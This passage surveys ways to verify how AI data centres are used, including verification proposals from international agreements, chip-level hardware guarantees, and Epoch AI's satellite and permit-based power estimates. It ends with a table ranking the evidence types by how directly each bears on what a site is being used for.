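*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a way to limit checking. Inspectors would first exclude chips that could not support a large training run, then verify that the rest were not being used for one. Training methods that tolerate slow links make it riskier to exclude medium-sized sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining evidence from several sources, including inspections, cameras in data centres, suppliers' records and satellite images. Protection for whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could work even if a developer spread training over many small clusters, because neither depends on the size of a building. Both proposals need governments and at least some companies to cooperate, and neither comes with a measured detection rate.

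Special hardware in the chips could provide more detailed information. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design that could verify claims about how a developer trained a model, including how much RL it used. This would address the distinction that the power studies do not resolve. However, the hardware would reveal nothing about data centres that lack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the broader design is still at an early stage, and warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

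### What satellite images and permits show

Most outside observers have no access to meters or chips. They rely on images, permits and company statements, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

Satellite images show when workers clear the land, put on roofs and install cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and calculates

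power for computing = capacity of one unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead accounts for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Its model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers.

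Permits often list the number and size of backup generators, which used to be a good guide to a site's peak power. Generators are a less reliable guide at the largest new sites, where some owners install much less backup, and Microsoft has installed none for the GPUs in Atlanta. Permits also describe plans that may change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official information with images of Colossus and a site in the United Arab Emirates, and found that announcements and permits did not always match activity at the sites.

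Thermal images from drones can show that a building is running. But pretraining and rollout generation draw almost the same power, so the heat gives little indication of which is taking place. The images also don't show the network fabric inside. Epoch AI's definition of a data centre covers neighbouring buildings that "may or may not be networked together". Analysts often infer even the number of chips from the power supply, the opening date and estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then.

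It can also be unclear who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site at 237 megawatts and the computing power of 199,000 H100s, but lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%, which means that much of the rest is at sites it does not track.

### Ranking the evidence

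The table ranks the evidence, assuming it is genuine, by how directly it bears on what a site is being used for. If the owner may be lying, a power meter that inspectors control could deserve more trust than the owner's job records or technical report. The table omits training-specific chips and missing backup power because they bear mainly on what the owner planned.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show about use | Who can obtain it |
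|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job records, or tamper-resistant records from the chips | The type and size of each job | The operator, or inspectors if such chips become available |
| 2 | A technical report that names the model, the site and the stage of training | That a particular run took place | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| 3 | Traffic on the fabric | How many chips exchange gradients at each step | The network's operator |
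| 4 | Power or other readings from individual chips | Whether a chip is training, but not the size of the job | A cloud provider, or inspectors with access |
| 5 | A fast power meter for the whole site | Whether a large synchronous job is running, unless the operator smooths the load | The utility or inspectors |
| 6 | Leases and statements of purpose | Who has the chips and what the tenant says they are for | Anyone, if the parties disclose them |
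| 7 | Hourly power data and thermal images | Whether the site is running and how heavily | The utility, or anyone with a suitable drone |
| 8 | Satellite images and permits | How much computing the site could support, and from when | Anyone |
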